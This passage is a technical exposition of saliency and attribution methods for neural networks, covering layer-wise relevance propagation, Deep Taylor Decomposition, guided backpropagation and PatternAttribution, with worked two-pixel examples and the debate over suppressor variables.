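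Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a combination of rules that had already become common practice. It uses the ε rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where negative contributions help the network separate one class from another, such as a cat from a dog. In the convolutional layers below, it uses the αβ rule, usually with α = 1 or 2. At the pixels, it uses either the zB rule or a flat rule that gives every input of a unit an equal share of the unit's relevance. This combination produced different maps for the cat and the dog in the same photograph.

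In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers because the positive and negative effects of individual pixels are hard to separate in a deep stack of convolutions. They prefer to assign relevance to a group of pixels together, which makes the map easier to read but loses some detail about what the network computes.

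The choice of layers that use the flat rule determines how coarse the map is. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the rule to the three lowest convolutional layers of VGG-16 and then to the network's entire convolutional part. The second map was a coarse patch over the animal, without details such as the fur pattern.

No combination of rules suits every network. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest defaulting to the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, since it has no further constants to set. They report that this rule tends not to be selective enough on typical image classifiers, but that it worked better than a combination of rules in a network that answers questions about images.

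### Batch normalisation and skip connections

After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear step based on averages from the training data, so a convolution followed by batch normalisation computes the same function as a single convolution with different weights. The z+ rule can still give different maps for the two versions.

Suppose a convolution computes x1 − x2, and batch normalisation then multiplies the result by −1 and adds 3. When x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the output is 2. If relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged, the z+ rule assigns all of it to x1, the only positive contribution to the convolution. Merging the two steps gives −x1 + x2 + 3, where x2 is the only pixel with a positive contribution.

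*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes merging the normalisation into the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer before running LRP. A layer with weights w and bias b then has weights s·w and bias s(b − mean) + shift, where s is the learned scale divided by the standard deviation. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, call this canonisation and extend it to more complicated architectures. In DenseNet, for example, a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next convolution, so they swap the normalisation and the ReLU, adjusting the ReLU's threshold to keep the function the same, and then merge. Canonisation makes the convention explicit, but it doesn't prove that the merged form yields the right explanation.

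In ResNet-50, relevance must be divided between each skip connection and the convolutions it bypasses. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) compares an equal split with a split in proportion to the absolute size of the two outputs, and adopts the second. If the skip connection contributes 3 and the convolutions −1, their shares are 75% and 25%. LRP-0 would give 150% and −50%. Both LRP-0 and the absolute-size split satisfy conservation, but the absolute-size split gives the convolutions a positive share even though they lowered the sum.

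Otsuki and colleagues found that their raw maps still concentrated too heavily on irrelevant regions, so they evened them out by rounding the values to eight levels. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that a variant of LRP that computes relative contributions left visible artefacts in the map whenever it added two branches of different magnitudes without normalising them first.

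### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues then offered a theory, called Deep Taylor Decomposition, from which several of the rules follow. It starts from a root point, an input near the image at which the score is zero. Ideally, the root point for a photograph of a building would be the same scene with only the building blurred out. A first-order Taylor expansion at the root point gives each pixel the relevance

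R_i = ∂f/∂x_i (root) · (x_i − root_i).

A good root point is hard to find in a deep network because the nearest one may look identical to the image, and the search can be slow or fail. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the expansion to one unit at a time, which makes the root points easy to calculate.

The unit h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5) equals 0.5 at (2, 1). If we lower only the input with a positive weight, the unit reaches zero at the root point (1.5, 1). The input differs from this point by (0.5, 0), and multiplying these differences by the weights (1, −1) gives relevances of (0.5, 0), the same result as the z+ rule. The nearest root point is (1.75, 1.25), which gives relevances of (0.25, 0.25). Always choosing the nearest root point yields the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The zB rule comes from searching for a root point only among permissible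 pixel values.

A hidden unit's relevance depends on everything above it, so the theory needs a further assumption for hidden layers. Montavon and colleagues approximate this relevance with a relevance model. In the version that requires no extra training, the relevance is the unit's activation times a positive constant, so each unit has the same form as h2 with rescaled weights. For a one-layer network with biases of zero or below, they prove that the w², z+ and zB rules conserve relevance and never produce negative values when the inputs lie in the range each rule was designed for. Ruling out negative values assumes that no pixel counts against the class.

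The test of the one-layer case used pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side and a network trained to detect only the digits 0 to 3. Most of the relevance fell on the digit to be detected. The w² rule gave blurred maps slightly out of line with the strokes, while the zB rule gave maps that matched the strokes better.

### How much does the theory determine?

The theory's weakness is that it works for h2 with any root point, so it doesn't determine how to divide the relevance between the inputs. The point (0.5, 0) is another root of the unit, and it gives relevances of (1.5, −1). These sum to 0.5, as do the relevances (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). For any two relevances that sum to 0.5, some point on the line x1 − x2 = 0.5 produces them. Restricting the inputs to real pixel values narrows the choice of root point but doesn't reduce it to one.

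Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove a stronger result for deep networks in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, plus any relevance remaining at the root point. If the root point is zero and has no relevance, the result is gradient × input, the noisy map that the theory was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the formula also includes the rate at which they move, and a suitable choice can justify any map. Sixt and Landgraf therefore call the theory "clearly insufficient".

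Sixt and Landgraf also object that the root points violate the theory's conditions. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer doesn't relax this condition. At each layer, the root point must still lie within a region where the rest of the network is linear.

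To check this, Sixt and Landgraf computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights, using LRP-0 and the γ, w² and z+ rules. For every rule, some root points fell in a different linear region from the input. Because the network was small and untrained, the experiment shows that the violation can occur but doesn't measure how often it occurs in VGG-16. They expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

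Samek and colleagues take the derivation as evidence that the rules are no longer merely heuristic. It does show which assumption about the inputs each rule corresponds to, which helps in choosing a rule for the pixel layer. But the proofs by Sixt and Landgraf show that the derivation doesn't guarantee a correct map, so trust in the rules has to come from tests on actual networks. Kindermans and colleagues took a more constructive approach and estimated the root points from data, which led to PatternAttribution.

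### Attention layers

The rules for convolutional networks don't cover attention, where both the weights and the values they multiply depend on the image. They also don't cover the softmax that produces those weights, or layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each image patch in most transformer blocks.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the first implementations of LRP for transformers used its rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the fully connected blocks between them. In 2024, Reduan Achtibat and colleagues supplied the missing rules in AttnLRP. According to *HiLRP* (2026), AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product, uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax, and passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged.

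The last of these rules passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged, which preserves the total. Doubling the activations before the normalisation barely changes its output, so the products of activation and derivative add up to almost zero. An LRP rule based on those products would lose nearly all the relevance there. Passing relevance through unchanged is a convention, though, because the normalisation does change the activations.

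Computing such a map requires few additions to ordinary backpropagation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements LRP for transformers as the input times a modified gradient, the same form that Ancona and colleagues derived for simpler networks. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the elementary operations that software records for backpropagation, so users don't have to write a new backward pass for every architecture.

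*Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies another place where relevance is lost. A vision transformer has no built-in record of where each patch came from, so it usually adds a position vector to the patch's representation. Relevance that flows into this vector belongs to the patch's location rather than its content. Earlier methods ignored this relevance, which broke conservation. *Revisiting LRP* provides rules for several kinds of position encoding.

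Some vision transformers merge neighbouring patches in deeper layers instead of keeping one flat grid. *HiLRP* reports that AttnLRP and an earlier method that combines relevance with attention gradients conserve relevance only on flat transformers. On transformers that merge patches, they either stop at an unsupported layer or lose conservation without warning. HiLRP uses the z+ rule at the steps that reduce resolution.

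Restoring conservation doesn't by itself make LRP the most faithful method. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compares methods by setting an image's 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve for the reverse order minus the area for the first order, so a higher score means the ranking better separates important patches from unimportant ones. On ImageNet, LRP scored 0.34. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers and ignores the class, scored 0.27. AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, scored 0.37, and BiCAM, which keeps negative as well as positive contributions, scored 0.38. The methods ranked in the same order on two sets of images containing objects from two classes. On the set drawn from Pascal VOC, the gap between rollout (0.15) and LRP (0.40) was much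 wider, and BiCAM scored 0.46.

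## How does guided backpropagation compute a map, and why does it look so sharp?

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps show crisp outlines where plain gradient maps show scattered specks. Much of that sharpness comes from the image itself, and even a network with random weights can produce it.

### The rule at each ReLU

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. In the backward pass, each ReLU receives a value from the layer above. It passes that value back if the value and the ReLU's input from the forward pass are both positive, and passes back zero otherwise. All other layers use their ordinary derivatives. Springenberg and colleagues block negative values in the backward pass because these come from units that lower the activation being explained.

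In the small network at the input (2, 1), both hidden units are on, but the rule drops the −1 that arrives at h2. Only h1 passes a signal back to the pixels, so the map is (1, 1).

The table compares guided backpropagation with the plain gradient and with the deconvolution network, an older method that checks only the sign of R. The last column is for a second class, whose score is g = h2 − h1, at an input where h2 is off.

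| Method | A ReLU passes R back if | Map for f at (2, 1) | Map for g at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Deconvolution network | R > 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The map (1, 1) doesn't measure sensitivity correctly, since a small change to x1 has no effect on f. It also doesn't divide the score between the pixels, because it sums to 2 and the score is 2.5. Multiplying the map by the pixel values gives (2, 1), which sums to 3, the score the network would have without h2. Deleting h2 would leave the map unchanged, so a user can't learn from the map that h2 lowers the score.

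The rule also breaks linearity. At (2, 1), the map for g is (1, −1). The negative value comes from h2's weight on x2. The scores f and g always add up to zero, but their maps at this point add up to (2, 0).

### From the deconvolution network to guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the deconvolution network to see which pattern in an image activates a given hidden unit. They kept that unit's activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and worked back to the pixels in three steps per layer:

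1. **Unpool.** Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region. The forward pass records where each maximum was, in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches, and the backward pass returns the value to that position.
2. **Rectify.** A ReLU removes negative values, because the activations in the original network are never negative.
3. **Filter.** The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, carry the result down to the layer below.

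Ordinary backpropagation handles pooling and convolution in the same way, so the two methods differ mainly at the ReLUs. Simonyan and colleagues had already described this connection when they introduced gradient maps.

The deconvolution network does not use the pattern of active ReLUs, so its only information about the particular image comes from the max-pooling switches. Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max pooling, and there the deconvolution network produced no recognisable structure from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation did produce recognisable structure, because the pattern of active ReLUs supplies information about the image. When they inserted max pooling into the trained network to obtain switches, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches. It also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvolution network when both were applied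 to a second network, which had used max pooling from the start.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) studied the same rule in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, where they called it DeSaliNet. They compared eight backward passes, combining two ways of reversing max pooling with four ways of reversing a ReLU. Object edges appeared only in the versions that removed negative values during the backward pass. Using the record of which ReLUs were active in the forward pass made the edges sharper. The pooling switches, which record the position of each maximum, mattered least.

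They explain the result with an analogy to the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Randomising the strength of every wave but keeping its position leaves the image's outlines visible. Similarly, the switches and active ReLUs record where filters responded but not how strongly, and removing negative values preserves the sign of the response.

### How random filters recover the image

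Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation can produce a sharp map from an untrained network. Their basic network has one convolutional layer, followed by ReLUs and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Every weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0. They prove that if the convolutional layer has enough filters, the map is approximately a rescaled copy of the input image, whichever class the user selects.

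The proof follows a single patch y of the image:

1. A filter w affects the map at this patch only if w · y > 0, so that its ReLU is on, and if the weight v from that ReLU to the class score is positive. It then adds v · w to the map.
2. With many filters, the sum of these terms is close to N times their average. Since v and w are independent, this is the average of max(0, v) times the average of w, counting w as zero whenever its ReLU is off.
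3. The average of max(0, v) is c/√(2π), which is positive and the same for every class.
4. Every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of y. In all other directions, positive and negative components are equally likely and cancel out. The average filter is therefore c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖, a rescaled copy of the patch.
5. Putting the overlapping patches back in their places rebuilds the image, if we ignore its borders and assume that all patches have about the same length ‖y‖.

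Both conditions in the rule are necessary. The plain gradient also lets negative values of v through, so v averages to zero and the patch cancels out, leaving noise. The deconvolution network includes filters whose ReLUs were off, so w averages to zero. With max pooling, the switches send values mostly to units that were on, so the deconvolution network also recovers the image, though less exactly.

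The filters' small size matters because the number of filters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs each one takes. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 inputs, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes all 150,528 inputs of a standard colour photograph, so the layer would need more than 5,000 times as many units.

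In a test on a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat in a convolutional network with random weights and 256 filters, while the gradient and the deconvolution network produced noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the photograph, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

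Depth made little difference. The same argument applies to a deep random network because the values that reach its first layer are still approximately independent with mean zero. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

### What changes after training

Trained filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. In VGG-16, the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

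The trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the map. When those layers were trained, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights.

Nie and colleagues also argue that maps for different classes should look alike. They observe that the weights into any two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, and infer that the modified gradients of these units are nearly the same. But two units' weights can have the same distribution even if they are arranged differently across the inputs. This argument is therefore weaker than the proof for random networks, and the case for trained networks depends on experiments.

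In one of these experiments, Nie and colleagues picked two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the two classes' maps. The average distance in the trained VGG-16 was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. ResNet-50 gave similar results, with a grid-like texture that they tentatively attribute to the network's skip connections.

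*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) compared the maps for each image's highest- and lowest-scoring classes. On VGG-16 and photographs from Pascal VOC, the edge patterns in the two maps had a correlation of 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.44 for the gradient. The two methods differ only in how they treat negative values, so that difference causes the higher correlation. LRP shows the same contrast, with a correlation of 0.99 for the z+ rule and 0.59 for LRP-0.

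Gradient maps can also be insensitive to the chosen unit or class, though less so than guided backpropagation maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that gradient maps barely changed when they started from a different unit in a deep layer, and Khakzar and colleagues found that the gradient maps of many images differed little between classes.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that guided backpropagation maps do contain information about the class. They used images with several labelled objects and found that the maps for different classes were zero at almost the same pixels. But the average values of two maps differed by up to 80%, a difference that software hides by rescaling each map before drawing it. When they normalised two maps and subtracted one from the other, the resulting difference map highlighted different parts of an animal depending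 on the class. On images altered to fool the network, changing the pixels marked by the difference map restored more accuracy than changing those marked by other maps.

So the claim that the maps have nothing to do with the network's decisions is too strong for trained networks. But users still can't tell from the usual picture, a single rescaled map, why the network chose one class over another. The sharpness doesn't make guided backpropagation better at finding objects either. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. With AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average overlap with the true outline was 55.6% for guided backpropagation and 57.1% for the blurrier gradient. Using the same blob for every photograph gave 46.3%.

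### Multiplying by Grad-CAM

A popular remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced both Grad-CAM and the combination. Grad-CAM takes the grid of activations from each filter in the last convolutional layer and weights it by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's values. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative sums to zero. For VGG-16, this gives a coarse 14 by 14 map that depends strongly on the class. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

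Selvaraju and colleagues showed people maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. People answered correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing, and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. They scored 53% with the deconvolution network, even though its maps look less attractive than those of guided backpropagation.

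They also covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two. Nearly all of Guided Grad-CAM's agreement with the network's behaviour therefore comes from Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation adds fine detail inside the region that Grad-CAM selects, such as a tiger cat's stripes, but that detail may appear only because the image has edges there.

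### Few settings, but it needs ReLUs

Guided backpropagation takes one backward pass and requires no baseline, number of steps or stabilising constant, but the user must choose which ReLUs follow the modified rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested the rule both on every ReLU and on only those in convolutional layers. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* generalises the rule by adding an adjustable threshold. A ReLU passes back the signal it receives from the layer above only if that signal times the ReLU's activation exceeds the threshold. Setting the threshold to zero gives guided backpropagation.

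The method depends much more on the type of activation function. In a model without ReLUs, such as a linear model, guided backpropagation just gives the gradient. Vision transformers typically use smooth functions such as GELU and Swish, which *DAVE* (2026) writes as the input times a gate. A ReLU's gate is either 0 or 1, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) explains that a GELU's gate varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so there is no clear point at which a unit counts as off. For an input of −0.5, a GELU outputs about −0.15 and has a derivative of about 0.13. A rule that requires a positive input would block the backward value there, while one that requires a positive derivative would let it through.

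Smooth activations also undermine the usual reading of the map. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, treats bright pixels as evidence that a feature is present, but notes that this wouldn't work if activations could be negative. Software may not warn users about the problem. Alber's sample code changes only layers that contain a ReLU and uses ordinary derivatives elsewhere, so it would return the plain gradient for a network that uses only GELUs.

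Researchers still use guided backpropagation on networks with ReLUs. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies recordings from people with a heart-rhythm disorder, to show which parts of a recording influenced each class score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) mentions it only as an earlier gradient method and notes its sharper, edge-like maps. Image recovery is also a problem for heart recordings, because the proof by Nie and colleagues treats the input as a one-dimensional list of numbers. In a network with small filters, guided backpropagation can reproduce the shape of a heartbeat just as it reproduces the outline of a cat in a photograph.

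## How does PatternAttribution compute a map, and what was it meant to correct?

PatternAttribution runs an ordinary backward pass, except that it multiplies every weight by a number estimated from training images. Kindermans and colleagues designed it after working out what gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP give for a linear model with two inputs. They considered all the results wrong. They argue that since a linear model is the simplest neural network, a method that fails on one deserves little trust on a network with millions of weights.

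### A linear model with two pixels

Their example is the model that subtracts glare from an object's brightness. If y is the brightness and ε the glare, the two pixels are

x = (1, 0) · y + (1, 1) · ε.

The weights w = (1, −1) recover y exactly.

Kindermans and colleagues use four terms for the parts of this example. The signal is (1, 0) · y, the part of the input that varies with the output. The distractor is (1, 1) · ε, which carries no information about y, but the model has to cancel it. The filter is the weight vector w, which extracts y from the data. The pattern is (1, 0), the direction in which the data move when y changes.

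Suppose y = 0.5 and ε = 2, so the pixels are (2.5, 2) and the score is 0.5. If the glare changes to ε = −2, the pixels become (−1.5, −2) and the score stays the same. The table shows the maps for both cases.

| Method | Map for ε = 2 | Map for ε = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | (2.5, −2) | (−1.5, 2) |
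| w² rule | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| z+ rule (LRP-α1β0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| PatternAttribution | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The gradient is the filter itself, and guided backpropagation gives the same result because the model has no ReLUs. Gradient × input includes the glare in both pixels. The two glare terms cancel when the pixel scores are added, but they remain in the map, and Kindermans and colleagues say such leftover terms cause the noise in LRP-0 maps. The z+ rule agrees with PatternAttribution at ε = 2 only by coincidence. At ε = −2, the second pixel makes the only positive contribution, so the z+ rule gives it the whole score.

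The filter is a poor guide to the signal because its direction depends on the distractor. If the glare reached the second pixel at half strength, the filter would have to be (1, −2), although the object would look the same. If instead the object also appeared in the second pixel at half strength, the filter would be (2, −2), which is longer but points in the same direction as (1, −1).

The problem disappears if the distractor has no structure. A model can't subtract noise that is independent in every pixel, so the smallest weights that recover y point along the pattern. The criticism therefore matters for deep networks only if the need to cancel distractors substantially shapes their units' weights, which is an empirical question.

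### Estimating the pattern from data

Any estimate of the signal should give the same output as the full input, but this requirement is too weak. In the two-pixel example, the estimate (0, −y) satisfies it and leaves a remainder of (y + ε, y + ε), which the filter cancels. But the remainder still varies with y, so it contains some of the signal.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore require that the remainder have no covariance with the output. If the estimated signal is a · y, with y = w · x, then

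cov[x − a · y, y] = 0, which gives a = cov[x, y] / var[y].

Each entry of a is the slope from regressing one input on the output. When the glare is independent of the object's brightness, cov[x, y] is (var[y], 0), so a = (1, 0), as it should be. Neuroimaging researchers already used this formula to interpret linear models.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) write the pattern as cov[x]w / (wᵀ cov[x] w), where cov[x] is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Calculating it requires example images but no labels, and the weights alone don't determine the result. Consider a unit that computes x1 + x2 from two independent inputs. If the inputs vary equally, the pattern is (0.5, 0.5). If x1 has three times the variance of x2, the pattern is (0.75, 0.25). Two users of the same network can therefore get different maps for the same image if they estimate the patterns from different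 photographs.

### A separate pattern for active ReLUs

A ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so the unit before it has to cancel distractors only when the ReLU's input is positive. The distractor may differ between positive and negative inputs. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate two patterns per unit, a₊ for positive inputs and a₋ for negative ones, and call the result the two-component estimator.

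To derive it, they split the covariance between the inputs and the output into a part from the positive cases and a part from the negative cases. They then require the signal to match the data in each part separately. This is a stronger condition than matching the total covariance, and it gives

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x] E[y]).

Here y is the value that enters the ReLU, E₊ is the average over cases where y is positive, and E is the average over all cases.

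Kindermans and colleagues state that this estimator also solves the two-pixel example, but this is true only if the glare averages zero. If y is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the glare averages 2, the formula gives a₊ = (4, 3), and the map at y = 0.5 is (2, −1.5). The average glare affects the result because the formula averages x over the positive cases but y over all cases. Subtracting each pixel's mean beforehand would fix the example. The zero-average condition is harder to meet in hidden layers, because their inputs are usually ReLU outputs, which are never negative and so average zero only if they are always zero.

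### The backward pass

PatternAttribution backpropagates the class score using w ⊙ a₊ in place of w, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the two-pixel example, w ⊙ a is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the score of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0). In Deep Taylor Decomposition terms, the method uses the estimated distractor as the root point.

The entries of w ⊙ a₊ sum to 1 for every unit, so an active unit passes on exactly the relevance it receives. An inactive ReLU blocks relevance, just as it blocks the gradient, so the map's total can differ from the score.

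PatternAttribution can assign an attribution to a black pixel coded as 0, because it doesn't multiply by the pixel values at the end. In a linear model, the map has the same proportions for every image, and only its overall scale changes with the score. In a deep network, the proportions change because different images activate different ReLUs.

PatternNet, which Kindermans and colleagues introduced alongside PatternAttribution, replaces w with a₊ alone. This estimates the signal, which PatternNet draws as an image in the original colours. Suppose the object contributed 2y to the first pixel, making the filter (0.5, −0.5). At y = 0.5, PatternNet would give (1, 0), the object's brightness in that pixel, while PatternAttribution would give (0.5, 0), the object's contribution to the score.

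Kindermans and colleagues computed the patterns for VGG-16 in 3 to 4 hours on 4 GPUs, and they note that training such a network takes several days. Once the patterns exist, each map takes about as much computation as one gradient.

### Experiments on VGG-16

To find out whether the units of a real network cancel distractors, Kindermans and colleagues measured how well different directions capture the signal in each unit of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For an estimated signal S(x), the measure is

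ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w · x, v · (x − S(x))).

The vector v is the weighting of the remainder that best predicts the unit's output. ρ is close to 0 if the remainder predicts the output well, and 1 if it contains no linear information about the output. Kindermans and colleagues estimated the patterns on half of the training images, fitted v on the other half, and evaluated the result on 50,000 validation images.

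Random directions captured almost nothing. The filter did somewhat better in the first layer but barely better than random in higher layers. The linear and two-component estimators captured much more throughout the network. They performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

Kindermans and colleagues derived their estimators from this measure, so the estimators' high scores are not surprising. The filter's low scores are more informative, because they suggest that the weights of VGG-16 mostly follow distractors, as in the two-pixel example.

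The second experiment tested whole maps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total attribution. They replaced up to 100 patches, about a sixth of the image, with each patch's average colour. If the ranking is good, the predicted class's probability should fall quickly.

The two-component estimator caused by far the fastest fall. Gradient × input came next, followed by the w² rule, the linear estimator and a random order. The linear estimator did poorly even though it had captured the signal well in the convolutional layers, so a high ρ in most units doesn't guarantee a good map. Its weakness in the fully connected layers may explain the result, since the backward pass goes through them first.

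This test compared only ways of estimating the signal within one framework. It did not rank PatternAttribution against Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation.

### Should a pixel that only cancels noise get credit?

PatternAttribution assigns zero to the glare pixel, even though the model uses it. Setting that pixel alone to 0 raises the score from 0.5 to 2.5. If the glare itself changes, both pixels change together and the score stays at 0.5. People disagree about the right map for this model because they disagree about which of these two changes an attribution should describe.

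Statisticians call a feature like the second pixel a suppressor variable. It improves predictions although it has no association with the target on its own. Suppressors are common outside toy examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need to adjust the reading for the patient's age. In photographs, lighting and weather can also be suppressors.

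Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, because people already assume this when they read maps. A radiologist who sees a map highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a sound model. A hiring model might put weight on an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex from other features, and a map that highlights sex would suggest the opposite.

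Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how much credit various methods assign to a suppressor. They used two features with correlated noise. Only the first feature differs between the classes, so the second is the suppressor. The best linear classifier weights them in the ratio 1 to −c · s1/s2, where s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the two features' noise and c is the correlation between them. If s1 = 3, s2 = 1 and c = 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign.

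They found that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, all give the suppressor nonzero importance, while the covariance-based pattern gives it exactly zero. Their formula for Integrated Gradients mistakenly contains squared feature values. For a linear model, the attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline, so the suppressor still gets nonzero importance whenever its value differs from its baseline.

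Wilming and colleagues also show that removing the suppressor makes predictions worse. A map that highlights the suppressor therefore scores as faithful on a deletion test, including the one with 9 by 9 patches. So PatternAttribution's success on that test doesn't support its treatment of suppressors.

The argument for giving the glare pixel credit is based on the network rather than the data. The image (2.5, 2) and the baseline (2.5, 0) differ only in the second pixel and have different scores, so the sensitivity axiom of Integrated Gradients requires that pixel to receive a nonzero attribution. Defenders of PatternAttribution can reply that this baseline corresponds to an object of brightness 2.5, which the training data never contain if y stays between −1 and 1. But tampering or a broken camera pixel can still produce such an input, and a user who took PatternAttribution's zero to mean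 that the second pixel was irrelevant would not expect the score to change.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the explanation's purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction about them need an explanation that is true to the model, while researchers looking for genes related to a disease need one that is true to the data. Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation can meet all of these needs.

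Even when a map correctly shows that the network uses a suppressor, the user may draw the wrong conclusion. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark that appears equally often in every class. A network may learn to subtract the watermark from the pixels underneath, and a map may then highlight it. The network's performance need not drop on images without the watermark, but a user who saw the map would probably suspect that the network had learned a shortcut and would fail on them. Similarly, in the two-pixel model, the pixels without glare are (y, 0) and the score is still y.

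The right map therefore depends on what the user wants to find out. PatternAttribution is better than the gradient for showing which part of the scene the network detected, but it is the wrong tool for finding which pixels could change the score, because a map for that purpose must include the glare pixel.

A user also can't identify suppressors just by looking for zeros in the map. PatternAttribution measures covariance with the network's output rather than with the true label, so a suppressor gets zero only if the network cancels the distractor completely. Suppose the weights in the example are (1, −0.5), which remove only half of the glare, and that y and ε are independent with equal variance. The map is then the score times (1.2, −0.2). This correctly describes the imperfect model, whose output still varies with the glare.

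### Patterns for nonlinear models

The guarantee about suppressors applies only to linear models. In photographs, the same pixel can show the object in one image and the background in another, so it has no fixed role as signal or distractor.

Looking at one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026) illustrate this in *cc-Shapley* with a target that is the product of two random features. The example works if the features are −1 or 1, because neither is then correlated with the product, although together they determine it. The paper uses 0 and 1 instead, so each feature carries some information by itself. PatternAttribution partly avoids this problem because it estimates patterns for individual units. A network can compute the product of the −1 and 1 features as |x1 + x2| − 1, using one ReLU for x1 + x2 and another for −x1 − x2. The pattern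 for each of these units is (0.5, 0.5) or its negative, so both features receive credit.

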